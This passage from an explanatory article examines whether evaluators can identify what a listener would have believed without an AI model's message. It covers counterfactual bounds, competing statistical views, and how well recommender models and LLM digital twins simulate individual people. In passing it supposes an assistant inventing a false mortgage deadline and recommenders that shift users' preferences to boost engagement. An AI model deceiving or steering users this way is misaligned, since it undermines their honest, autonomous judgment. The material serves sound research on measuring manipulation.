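|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the split | 60% | 40% | 20–60% | 33–100% |
| First-time borrowers | 90% | 20% | 70–80% | 78–89% |
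| Experienced borrowers | 30% | 60% | 0–30% | 0–100% |
| Everyone, using the split | 60% | 40% | 35–55% | 58–92% |

Knowing who is experienced narrows the overall range from 40 points to 20. It also refutes monotonicity, because the message cuts belief among experienced borrowers by 30 points and so must put off at least 15% of the whole population. The original results were compatible with the message putting off nobody.

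The gain is uneven, though, and learning more about a listener can make a verdict on her less certain. If a first-time borrower heard the message and believes it, the evaluator can now conclude that the message probably made the difference. It can conclude nothing about an experienced borrower in the same position, because all of the experienced borrowers who believed the message might have held that belief without hearing it, or none might. Before the evaluator learned that the borrower was experienced, it could have put the probability that the message made the difference at one third or more.

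The formula also shows how good the prediction has to be. Within each group, the range for the share who believe only because of the message is as wide as the smallest distance from either of the group's two rates to 0% or 100%. For first-time borrowers, 90% is 10 points from 100%, so the range is 10 points wide. For experienced borrowers, 30% is 30 points from 0%, so the range is 30 points wide. To narrow the range to a single value, the predictor has to know features that make each listener's response certain in at least one of the two cases, with the message or without it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) proves this and, for the case where an experiment provides the only data, calls such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs".

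How confidently an evaluator can say what a listener would otherwise have believed depends on the message. If the assistant had invented a deadline of this Friday for Ana's mortgage offer, practically nobody would believe in that deadline without having heard it from the assistant, so an evaluator could be almost certain that anyone who heard the claim and believes it does so because of the message. But a general impression that switching is a good idea has many possible sources, and the predictor would need to know almost everything that could have influenced Ana that evening. That would be hard for any user model, since people often don't repeat their own answers when asked again, as Graham found even for those who said they were certain.

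### Which effects are identifiable

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under stated assumptions, enough data of the available kind would determine its value. The average shift in credence among listeners with the same known features is identifiable from a randomised experiment, but whether the message shifted a particular listener's credence by more than a given threshold generally is not.

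An experiment on many borrowers whose known features all match Ana's might find that, without the reply, half end up with a credence of 0.20 and half with 0.70. With the reply, half end up at 0.45 and half at 0.95. The reply therefore raises the average credence by 0.25, from 0.45 to 0.70. It may have raised everyone's credence by 0.25, or it may have raised those who would have been at 0.20 to 0.95 and lowered those who would have been at 0.70 to 0.45. If the test counts upward shifts of more than 0.20 as manipulation, the reply manipulated everyone in the first case and half of them in the second, but the experiment's results would be the same.

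Asking participants for their credence beforehand would help, because somebody who starts at 0.20 will probably stay near 0.20 if nothing happens. But the evaluator would be inferring this from other people to whom nothing happened. If those people's credences changed by different amounts, the evaluator would still be unsure how much a given participant's would have changed, though less unsure than before.

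*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the general condition for scores that depend on both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Data can determine the expected value of such a score if it is a sum of separate amounts, one for each possible outcome, and earlier work by Koch and Imai showed that no wider class of scores has this property. The average shift meets this condition because it is one credence minus another. A threshold does not, because it applies to the gap between two credences of the same person, and the evaluator would need to know both together.

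### Equal averages, different harms

Richens and colleagues give an example of why the difference can matter. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but doctors prefer the first, which never kills anybody who would have lived.

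Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, or zero if she would have been no better off. Here the default is no treatment. The treatment that kills nobody has an expected harm of 0. The other kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.10. The average effect of a treatment is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so a system that maximises this average effect will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

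These figures depend on knowing how each treatment works. A trial comparing either one with no treatment would find survival rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues state that outcome statistics alone can't identify that share.

Two messages can have the same average effect on belief but affect individual listeners differently. A patient explanation of mortgage fees might persuade some listeners and not change the others' beliefs. A frightening story might persuade more listeners but lead others, who would otherwise have reached the right conclusion, to believe the opposite. If the average credence were the same in both cases, an evaluator that measured only averages would rate the two messages as equal.

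### Does anybody need the individual answer?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that decisions don't require knowing what would have happened. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), he defends an approach to cause and effect based on decision theory, which he says he has pursued "pretty much single-handedly". A doctor choosing a treatment needs to forecast how patients like this one will do on each option. Only the forecast for the chosen treatment will be tested, and what would have happened on the other option doesn't affect how the patient fares. Dawid and Senn reject Pearl's proposals for personalised medicine as "dangerously misguided". On their view, an assistant deciding what to tell Ana should forecast what she will believe after each possible reply and choose on that basis.

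Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue the opposite in *Personalized Decision Making*. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. This could be because the drug has no effect on who dies, or because it saves 10% of patients and kills a different 10%. Most patients would happily take a harmless drug that relieves pain, but many would refuse one that might kill them.

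They also show that people's own choices can add to the evidence from an experiment about how those people would respond. In their main example, 49% of men survive in a trial if they get the drug and 21% if they don't. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose to take it, and 70% of both the takers and the avoiders survive. The surviving takers are therefore 49% of all men, which is also the survival rate when everybody gets the drug, so the avoiders would all have died on it. The surviving avoiders are 21% of all men, which is the survival rate when nobody gets the drug, so the takers would all have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women have nearly the same results in the trial, but their choices imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none.

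An evaluator could try this with messages by comparing people who chose to open an article with people who received it at random. The calculation works only if each person would respond the same way whether she chose the treatment or was assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that this is doubtful even for drugs. It is more doubtful for an article, which a person may read differently if she went looking for it.

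Mueller and Pearl criticised an earlier article by Sarvet and Stensrud and called the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the men's own intentions are a known feature like any other. Among men who would avoid the drug, it lowers survival from 70% to zero, so a doctor needs only an ordinary forecast for that group to decide not to prescribe it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever the combined data imply that a treatment harms somebody, the data also imply that it harms, on average, either those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. Mueller and Pearl's example gives exact figures only because each of these groups was certain to die under one of the two options.

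The rejoinder is convincing about decisions, but it shows only that the two approaches agree on whether the data prove that any harm occurred. It doesn't establish how much harm there was or who suffered it. In the mortgage experiment, both approaches would show that the message puts off some experienced borrowers, but neither would show whether an experienced borrower who heard the message and believes it would have believed it anyway.

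Which view an evaluator needs therefore depends on the verdict they are asked for. Forecasts are enough to choose between replies, to penalise an assistant during training, or to report that a reply raises credence by 0.25 on average among borrowers like Ana when a neutral summary would raise it by 0.15. They would also be enough to apply much of the EU's ban, since the Commission's guidelines normally consider the average member of a group and require only a likely effect. On Dawid and Senn's view, forecasts don't support the claim that the assistant manipulated Ana, or a demand that its maker compensate her. On Pearl's view, an evaluator can make such claims, but usually as a range, such as 78% to 89% for a first-time borrower. Dawid has himself studied this kind of backward-looking question with Monica Musio, so he and Pearl disagree mostly about the role it should play in decisions.

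### Trouble with weighing individual harms

An evaluator that counts individual harms has to decide how heavily to weigh them. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes a choice between a gun with one bullet in six chambers and a gun with one bullet in seven. Suppose a rule gives half as much credit for a life saved by choosing the seven-chamber gun as for a life saved by choosing the six-chamber gun. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, an evaluator following this rule would choose the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill.

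Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in other settings. A judge might find that cash bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12%. The judge might then decide that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people would likewise blame an assistant more for misleading a listener than for failing to correct one. An evaluator that shared this attitude could prefer a reply that leaves more people misinformed overall.

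Comparing replies in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a case where this happens when treatments are ranked by which is less likely to leave a patient worse off than the alternative. Koch and colleagues give a similar example, which applies equally well to replies. Suppose the accuracy of a listener's belief is scored from 1 to 9. Reply A leads to a score of 2, 4 or 9, reply B to 1, 6 or 8, and reply C to 3, 5 or 7, each with a probability of one third. If the outcomes are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Koch and colleagues show that the circle disappears if the decision-maker evaluates all the options together. Measuring every reply against one fixed baseline would also avoid it.

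### Whether there is always a fact to compute

So far we have assumed that there is a definite answer to what Ana would have believed, even if nobody can find it, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one. In the approach Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 and David Lewis developed in 1973, "if the assistant had stayed silent, Ana's credence would be 0.45" is true if her credence is 0.45 in the possible world most like ours except that the assistant stays silent.

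If several such worlds are equally similar to ours and her belief differs between them, the predictor has no single correct number to find on either Lewis's or Stalnaker's account. Suppose that in one world she goes to bed and stays at 0.40, and in another she rings her bank and reaches 0.60. For Lewis, a claim about what she would believe is true only if it holds in all of the closest worlds, so it is false that she would be at 0.40 and also false that she would be at 0.60. Stalnaker holds that one world always counts as the closest, but that our language and the facts may not settle which. In that case, he treats each claim as neither true nor false, although it is still true that she would be at either 0.40 or 0.60.

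Structural causal models avoid some of this vagueness by requiring an exact change. Pearl (2017) explains in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that they normally exclude suppositions of the form "had X been this or that", whereas Lewis's approach gives every supposition a truth value. "Had the assistant given some other honest reply" is normally excluded because there are many honest replies. Pearl extends the models to such cases by shifting probability among possible worlds. The evaluator could also name a specific reply.

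Chance raises a more general difficulty. If someone had tossed a fair coin, it might have landed tails, so it seems wrong to say that it would have landed heads. Alan Hájek argues that the same is true of a coin with only a tiny chance of landing tails, since it still might have. If the world is chancy at bottom, as quantum physics suggests, then almost anything might have turned out differently, and most ordinary counterfactuals are false. This includes "if I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen", because there was a minute chance that it wouldn't.

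Many philosophers resist this conclusion, often by arguing that speakers are entitled to ignore remote possibilities. Ana's case is a problem even if they are right, because the possibility that she would have rung her bank isn't remote. But much of what makes her unpredictable may not be chance in Hájek's sense. For example, whether a friend phones her that evening may follow from facts that a predictor could in principle record.

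The predictor could report a probability for each belief Ana might have held without the assistant's reply, such as a 75% chance of 0.40 and a 25% chance of 0.60. The average is 0.45, the figure we have been using for silence. Her shift is then +0.30 with a probability of 75% and +0.10 with a probability of 25%, so there is a 75% chance that the reply moved her by more than 0.20. The test now needs a second threshold, for how probable a large shift has to be before the evaluator calls the reply manipulative.

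One of the two ways to obtain such probabilities is to treat the outcome of each option as a chance from the start, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do. An evaluator would then compare a first-time borrower's 90% chance of believing if she gets the message with her 20% chance if she doesn't. Both numbers are forecasts, so Dawid could accept them. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to convert a rule about individual harms into a rule about chances. They also show that, under mild conditions, the converted rule leads to the same choices as one that ignores counterfactuals, so causing harm no longer counts as worse than failing to help.

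Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, still asks what would have happened to the individual. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent hidden variables just to make the world deterministic, and shows that even simple situations can lack a realistic deterministic model. But he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals have probabilities. If a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, then knowing how chance turned out with the message doesn't help predict how it would have turned out without it. In the original experiment, this gives a single probability instead of a range. Since 40% believe without the message, if a participant heard the message and believes it, there is a 60% chance they would not have believed it otherwise.

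The 60% figure is correct only if the model includes every cause. Once the evaluator accounts for whether borrowers are first-time or experienced, the chance is 80% for first-time borrowers and 40% for experienced ones. Three quarters of the people who heard the message and believe it are first-time borrowers, so the average for believers is 70%, not 60%. Beckers accepts that complete models are hard to find in practice, but counts computer programs, including AI systems, among the exceptions, because the people who built them can establish that nothing is missing. Nobody can establish that for a model of Ana, and each newly discovered influence on her could change the figure again.

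## How well learned models simulate individual people

To apply Pearl's three steps to Ana, an evaluator needs a user model, which simulates a particular listener or kind of listener. Researchers who want to simulate real people use data about them instead of inventing a rule, as we did for Ana. They use this data in two main ways.

One way to simulate a person is to give a language model a long record of that person's answers and then have it answer a new question as they would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. The model itself stays the same for every person, and only the text before the question changes. The other way is to train a neural network on records of what many people saw and chose, so that it learns to track something the records don't contain, such as each person's changing preferences.

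Researchers have tested digital twins of thousands of real people, but only against answers those people actually gave. The second approach has produced an algorithm for counterfactuals, which its designers tested only on simulated users.

### Estimating what a user would have preferred

The algorithm comes from the 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues. For example, after a user has picked one item from each of ten lists shown by a recommender, the algorithm estimates what she would now prefer if a different recommender had chosen the lists from the start.

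The rule that Carroll and colleagues assume connects preferences to choices is a standard one from economics, the conditional logit model:

probability of choosing an item ∝ (item's share of the list) × e^(β × match)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", the match is how well the item fits the user's current preferences, and β is how consistently she picks items that fit. If two items are equally common and their matches are 1 and 0, she picks the better match 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 4.

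A network then learns to track users' preferences, even though the training data doesn't include them. It uses the lists and choices so far to assign a probability to each preference the user might have next. The choice rule converts these into probabilities for the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the choices users actually made get high probabilities.

The counterfactual estimate takes three steps:

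1. Estimate where the user started. One network reads everything after her first choice and guesses her initial preferences. The algorithm then adjusts the guess, giving more weight to preferences that would have made her first choice likely.
2. Simulate forward under the other recommender. That recommender produces a list, a second network predicts the user's preferences from her estimated starting point and the simulated history so far, and the choice rule produces a simulated choice. The algorithm adds this choice to the history and repeats the process.
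3. Run the simulation many times and average the results.

This is a learned version of abduction, action and prediction, but its abduction step recovers less. Carroll and colleagues point out that a complete model would also infer everything else about the user that affects how she changes, and that leaving this out makes the estimate less accurate. In Ana's case, a similar model would recover her initial credence of 0.40 but not how much she trusts the assistant.

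Carroll and colleagues have no true counterfactuals to train the second network on, so they train it to reproduce each user's actual history, given her estimated starting point. Its counterfactual estimates are good only if the patterns it learned still hold when a different recommender picks the lists, and the researchers warn that they may not hold if the two recommenders are very different.

They also concede that several sets of beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices, so the correct set may not be identifiable even when the choice rule is assumed. This caused no trouble in their experiments, which they credit to the form they imposed on the network's estimates, a mixture of bell curves around a circle. That form suited the simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle, but nobody knows what form would suit a real person.

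Of the 10,000 simulated histories, each containing ten choices, 7,500 were used for training and the rest for checking. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in some parts of the range of preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to push them there. The baseline was the random recommender, which here shows the same even mix of items whatever the user does. This allowed the network to learn to output the counterfactual preferences directly, a shortcut that meant the experiments did not run the general algorithm in its pure form.

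Carroll and colleagues then compared the estimated scores with the true ones. One score measures how well the items users chose match the preferences they would have had under the baseline. A negative score means that, with those baseline preferences, the users would on balance have disliked the items.

| Recommender's goal | Trained on | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | The simulated users | −1.09 | 2.05 |
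| Engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | The simulated users | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Engagement only | The learned model of those users | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | The learned model of those users | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The estimates correctly rank both recommenders with a penalty above both without one, which would be enough for a designer choosing between the two kinds. But an evaluator that compares a shift with a threshold needs the size of the shift, and the estimates have the wrong sign for the two recommenders that changed their users most.

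All of this concerns preferences rather than beliefs. To adapt the method to Ana, someone would have to replace the choice rule with one that connects her credence to her actions, and as we have seen, such a rule is hard to justify. Carroll and colleagues also expect real people to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, partly because people's beliefs about the world affect their preferences. Learning these changes could take much more data, and more varied data.

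### Twins built from a person's own answers

Much of the recent interest in digital twins goes back to 2024, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour AI-conducted interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results. Park's team asked participants the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and divided each simulation's accuracy by how often the participant repeated their own answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey, the simulations scored 0.83 with interviews alone and 0.86 with interviews and survey answers. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. For economic games, the score was 0.66.

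Self-consistency is how often people repeat their own answers. It is a sensible yardstick for a twin, since we can hardly expect a twin to match an answer that the person herself would not give again, but a twin can exceed it. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance of answering yes each time she is asked a certain question, and otherwise answers no. She will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, so its score, which is its match rate divided by her self-consistency, is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. A twin can therefore match a person's self-consistency and still have room to improve.

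The data from those interviews are not public, so many later studies use a dataset called Twin-2K-500, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected from 2,058 Americans. Each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original twins were 71.7% accurate on questions they hadn't seen. This was 87.7% of the participants' self-consistency, which was therefore about 82%. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested, such as people's tendency to answer differently when a question is reworded.

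Newer models have not clearly improved on that accuracy. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same data with six other models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. The number of behavioural effects they reproduced varied much more, from 5 to 11 out of 16. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 but was not the most accurate.

Some of these failures occurred because the models had knowledge that the people they simulated lacked. When people guess how many countries there are in Africa, an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand tends to pull their guesses towards it. Twins running on the model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. An evaluator with this flaw would be bad at assessing messages that exploit ignorance, because its simulated listeners would already know the facts.

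### Why an accurate twin can know little about a person

The most thorough test of the Twin-2K-500 twins is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025). They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article, and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

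They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
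| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. Without any information about the person, the model's accuracy was only 0.014 lower.

A model can be highly accurate without using any information about the individual, because most people's answers are close to the average. If half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5, a model that predicts 4 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.833, although its predictions don't distinguish between the two halves. Even random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds.

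A model can also learn something about individuals without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the predictions now correctly show which person feels less in control. This is roughly what happened with one real outcome of this kind, where the full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

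Twins can get the average effect of a message right without predicting whom it affected. Wang and colleagues examined a classic framing experiment, in which people tend to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 among people and 0.94 among their twins, measured in units of the typical spread of answers. But among people who saw the same version of the question, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw each version would have left the average effect unchanged and made the predictions for individuals hardly any worse.

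In another of the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues examined, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign even though the correlation was 0.260, the highest of all. The median correlation across the experiments was only 0.028. Passing a test on average effects is therefore no evidence that an evaluator can tell Ana from other borrowers.

Newer models have improved more at simulating averages than at simulating individuals. Wang and colleagues had several models simulate a survey of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's attitudes. The average deviation from the human results fell from 44.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, but the correlation with individual answers rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Between two versions of Qwen, the average deviation fell from 18.0 points to 15.8, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187.

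### How much the right information helps

Correlations can be much higher than this. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, with the model Gemma 4, and the highest correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. Both measures rose as the twins received more of each person's answers, though the last quarter of the information added little. Twins were more accurate when the model received the raw list of questions and answers rather than a written summary of the person.

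The German twins probably had an easier task than those of Peng and colleagues, because the German twins answered further questions from the same survey. People's answers about their job and family presumably reveal a good deal about their other answers on everyday life. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, such as algorithms that screen job applicants. Judging a message to Ana may be closer to that task, unless the evaluator has seen her react to many similar messages.

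The relevance of the information also seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had twins fill in a personality questionnaire, those given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as those given the full record, and those given only demographic facts did much worse. Ordinary writing may be a poor substitute for such answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social media posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the errors. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better. Still, an assistant's record of Ana consists mostly of messages she wrote for reasons other than describing herself, so it resembles those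 posts more than a 500-question survey.

Twins also represent some people better than others. In Di Cursi and colleagues' study, the models often predicted scores close to the middle for people whose actual scores were very high or very low. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. An evaluator with the same weakness would make more mistakes about poorer listeners and those with strong convictions, which is worrying if manipulators target these groups.

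### Predicting how a belief will change

An evaluator needs to predict how a message changes somebody's belief, which is harder to test than predicting survey answers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Participants gave their views on three topics, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree": whether everyone should receive a basic income, whether penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and whether drugs such as Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. They then read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

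Six language models predicted each person's second answer from the comments, the person's first answer, her familiarity with the topic, her demographic details and her personality scores. The table gives the average size of each model's errors in scale points, and the average difference between the real and predicted answers, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

| Model | Average size of error | Average difference |
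|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Only Llama's predictions were clearly biased in one direction. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second largest errors, so it was often wrong about individuals even though it was almost exactly right about the group.

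By Peng and colleagues' measure, these errors amount to an accuracy of 77% to 84%. But the models were given each person's first answer, and people often don't change their answers. A rule that always predicted no change would have an average error equal to the average size of people's real changes. Pohl and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison, so it is unclear whether any of the models did better than the rule.

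The first answer was essential. In a second test, the models had to guess it from the person's other details, and all six predicted too few strong opinions. When they then used their own guesses to predict the second answers, all six produced clearly biased results. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate similarly in longer simulations, where each predicted belief becomes the starting point for the next. An evaluator that simulates a whole conversation between Ana and her assistant would face this problem.

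Even when the models were given participants' real first answers, the simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but tended to move less when they changed. A model that predicts many small shifts will miss the few large ones that a test with a threshold is meant to detect.

The models were also poor at predicting which comments people found convincing. The correlation between their rankings and the participants' was between −0.04 and 0.02, which is no better than chance. Participants often disagreed with each other about the best comment, whereas a model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating.

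Some models were sensitive to wording that made little difference to people. A random half of the participants saw each statement in a negative version, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income". Average support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points among those who saw the positive version and by 0.36 among those who saw the negative one. Gemini predicted a fall of 0.54 points with the positive version and 0.05 with the negative one.

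Demographic and personality details did not consistently help. When Pohl and colleagues removed one or both kinds of detail for three of the models, the average differences sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. Among the participants, these details barely predicted who would change their mind, so they could not have helped even a perfect model much.

The comments came from a public forum, so the models' training data may have included them, along with other people's reactions. If so, the results probably overstate the models' ability.

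### Judging arguments and following the crowd

Two other studies from 2026 tested simulated belief change in different settings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, and asked eight models to judge every reply separately. The models were wrong in 41.1% (GPT-5.5) to 46.1% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

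The type of mistake depended heavily on the role the researchers assigned. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author of the post, 37.6% of its judgments wrongly predicted that a reply would succeed, and 8.0% missed a success. When it predicted the author's reaction as an outside observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. An evaluator using this model could therefore rate most messages as influential, or hardly any, depending on which role its instructions assigned, a choice that has nothing to do with the listener.

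These results come from a harsh test of what a user model could do, because the models' only information about each author was the post. The human verdicts are also imperfect, because an author who did not acknowledge a reply may have accepted it later in the discussion, and an acknowledgement doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete change of mind.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, May 2026) studied social pressure instead of arguments. In an earlier experiment, 341 people had rated how far they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, then seen other participants' views and had a chance to revise their own. Twelve open models simulated each person from demographic details and personality scores. The highest correlation between real and simulated initial beliefs was 0.31, and the correlation between real and simulated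 changes in belief was weak for every model.

Eleven of the twelve models moved towards the views around them more than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. An evaluator with this tendency would overestimate how much appeals to what everybody else thinks affect a listener's belief. Two thirds of the statements were false, and reasoning models tended to disagree with the statements more than people did. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have detected the falsehoods, which would be another case of a model using knowledge that the person it simulates lacks.

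### Which failures a better model could remove

Some of these failures look like faults in the models. A more capable system could learn to ignore facts that the listener doesn't know, to leave most opinions unchanged and to resist the views of others as much as people do. Pohl and colleagues tested further models and found that larger models in a family generally made smaller errors, with an error of 0.69 for the largest version of Gemma 4. However, Proma and colleagues found that larger models were not always better.

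Researchers can correct errors that point in the same direction for everyone without a better model, by measuring them on a sample of real people and subtracting them. In Wang and colleagues' study of political attitudes, data from 500 people reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average deviation from 46.6 points to 3.5. But such a correction moves every prediction in a group by the same amount, so it adds no information about who differs from the average. When Zhang and Ma corrected their twins' personality scores, the average differences from the human scores almost disappeared, but the correlations with people's answers to individual questions hardly changed.

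Some prediction errors come from missing data. If two people have the same age, income and personality scores but opposite views on basic income, no model can predict from those details who holds which view. Pohl and colleagues' models failed without the first answer partly for this reason, and a superhuman predictor with the same details would also make mistakes. It would do better only if it had other records, such as what each person had said about the subject before.

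It's harder to say why more than 500 answers per person helped the twins of Peng and colleagues so little. The models may have made poor use of the answers. The twins' responses were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). If poor use of the answers is the cause, better models should eventually help, though switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not. Alternatively, the answers may contain little information about how somebody will react to an unfamiliar situation, in which case only different data would help.

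People's inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict them. If Ana answers yes 80% of the time for no reason anyone could detect in advance, no predictor can be right about more than 80% of her answers. But some apparent inconsistency may be due to missing data, such as her mood or the previous question. The 82% self-consistency of the Twin-2K-500 participants therefore measures how much people's answers vary, but not how much of that variation is unpredictable.

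Inconsistent answers also make it hard to tell what the models in these tests failed to predict. All of Pohl and colleagues' participants read comments, so no group answered the same question twice without reading any. Some participants might have changed their answers anyway, as many people do in surveys, so part of the change that the models missed may have had nothing to do with the comments.

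## Baselines that can be checked by experiment: earlier belief, no message and a different message

Pohl and colleagues could have asked another random group the same question twice, showing them nothing in between, to find out how much of their participants' change was due to the comments. A comparison group like this provides only an average, but that is enough to detect a predictor whose forecasts are wrong for people in general. Researchers can set up such groups for three of the five baselines, because real people can hold their earlier belief, receive no message, or receive a different honest one.

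### Earlier belief

Earlier belief is the easiest of the three baselines for a predictor. If somebody asks Ana for her credence before the conversation and she answers 0.40, that is the baseline, and the predictor has no counterfactual to compute. If nobody asks, the predictor has to infer her credence from what she wrote and did beforehand. An experimenter can check such inferences by asking a random sample of users for their credences just before they open the assistant.

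Even direct answers contain errors, and subtracting one answer from another combines their errors. Suppose a listener's credence stays at 0.50, but each of her answers is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low. A quarter of the time, her first answer will be too low and her second too high, which looks like a rise of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.20, the evaluator would conclude that the assistant had manipulated a quarter of such listeners upwards and another quarter downwards, when it hadn't affected any of them. A better predictor could reduce this problem by checking each answer against other records of what the listener thinks.

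The main fault of using Ana's earlier belief as the baseline is that everything she learns and every ordinary change of mind counts as influence. How much this matters depends on the time between the two measurements. Little else happens to a person during a ten-minute chat, so her earlier belief is often a fair substitute for what she would have believed without the chat. Over two months, she will also read the news and talk to friends. Even in ten minutes, thinking about a question can change someone's answer. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) therefore had its control group record a short spoken statement of their views on feminism while other participants discussed the topic with GPT-4o. This separated the effect of the AI from the effect of deliberation.

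Without a control group of this kind, a shift from earlier belief is hard to interpret, though comparing shifts between groups can still be informative. In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who received no disclosure about the chatbot. Everyone in the study talked to it, so we can't tell how much of that rise would have happened anyway. But support rose by only 6.3 points in a group that first saw the chatbot's instructions. Ordinary drift should have been the same in both groups, so seeing the instructions must explain the difference.

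### What Ana would have done instead

For the no-message baseline, the predictor has to work out how Ana would have spent the evening. Say there is a 60% chance she would have forgotten the question and stayed at 0.40, a 30% chance she would have searched the web and reached 0.50, and a 10% chance she would have rung her brother, who is pleased with his new mortgage, and reached 0.60. The weighted average is the 0.45 we have been using.

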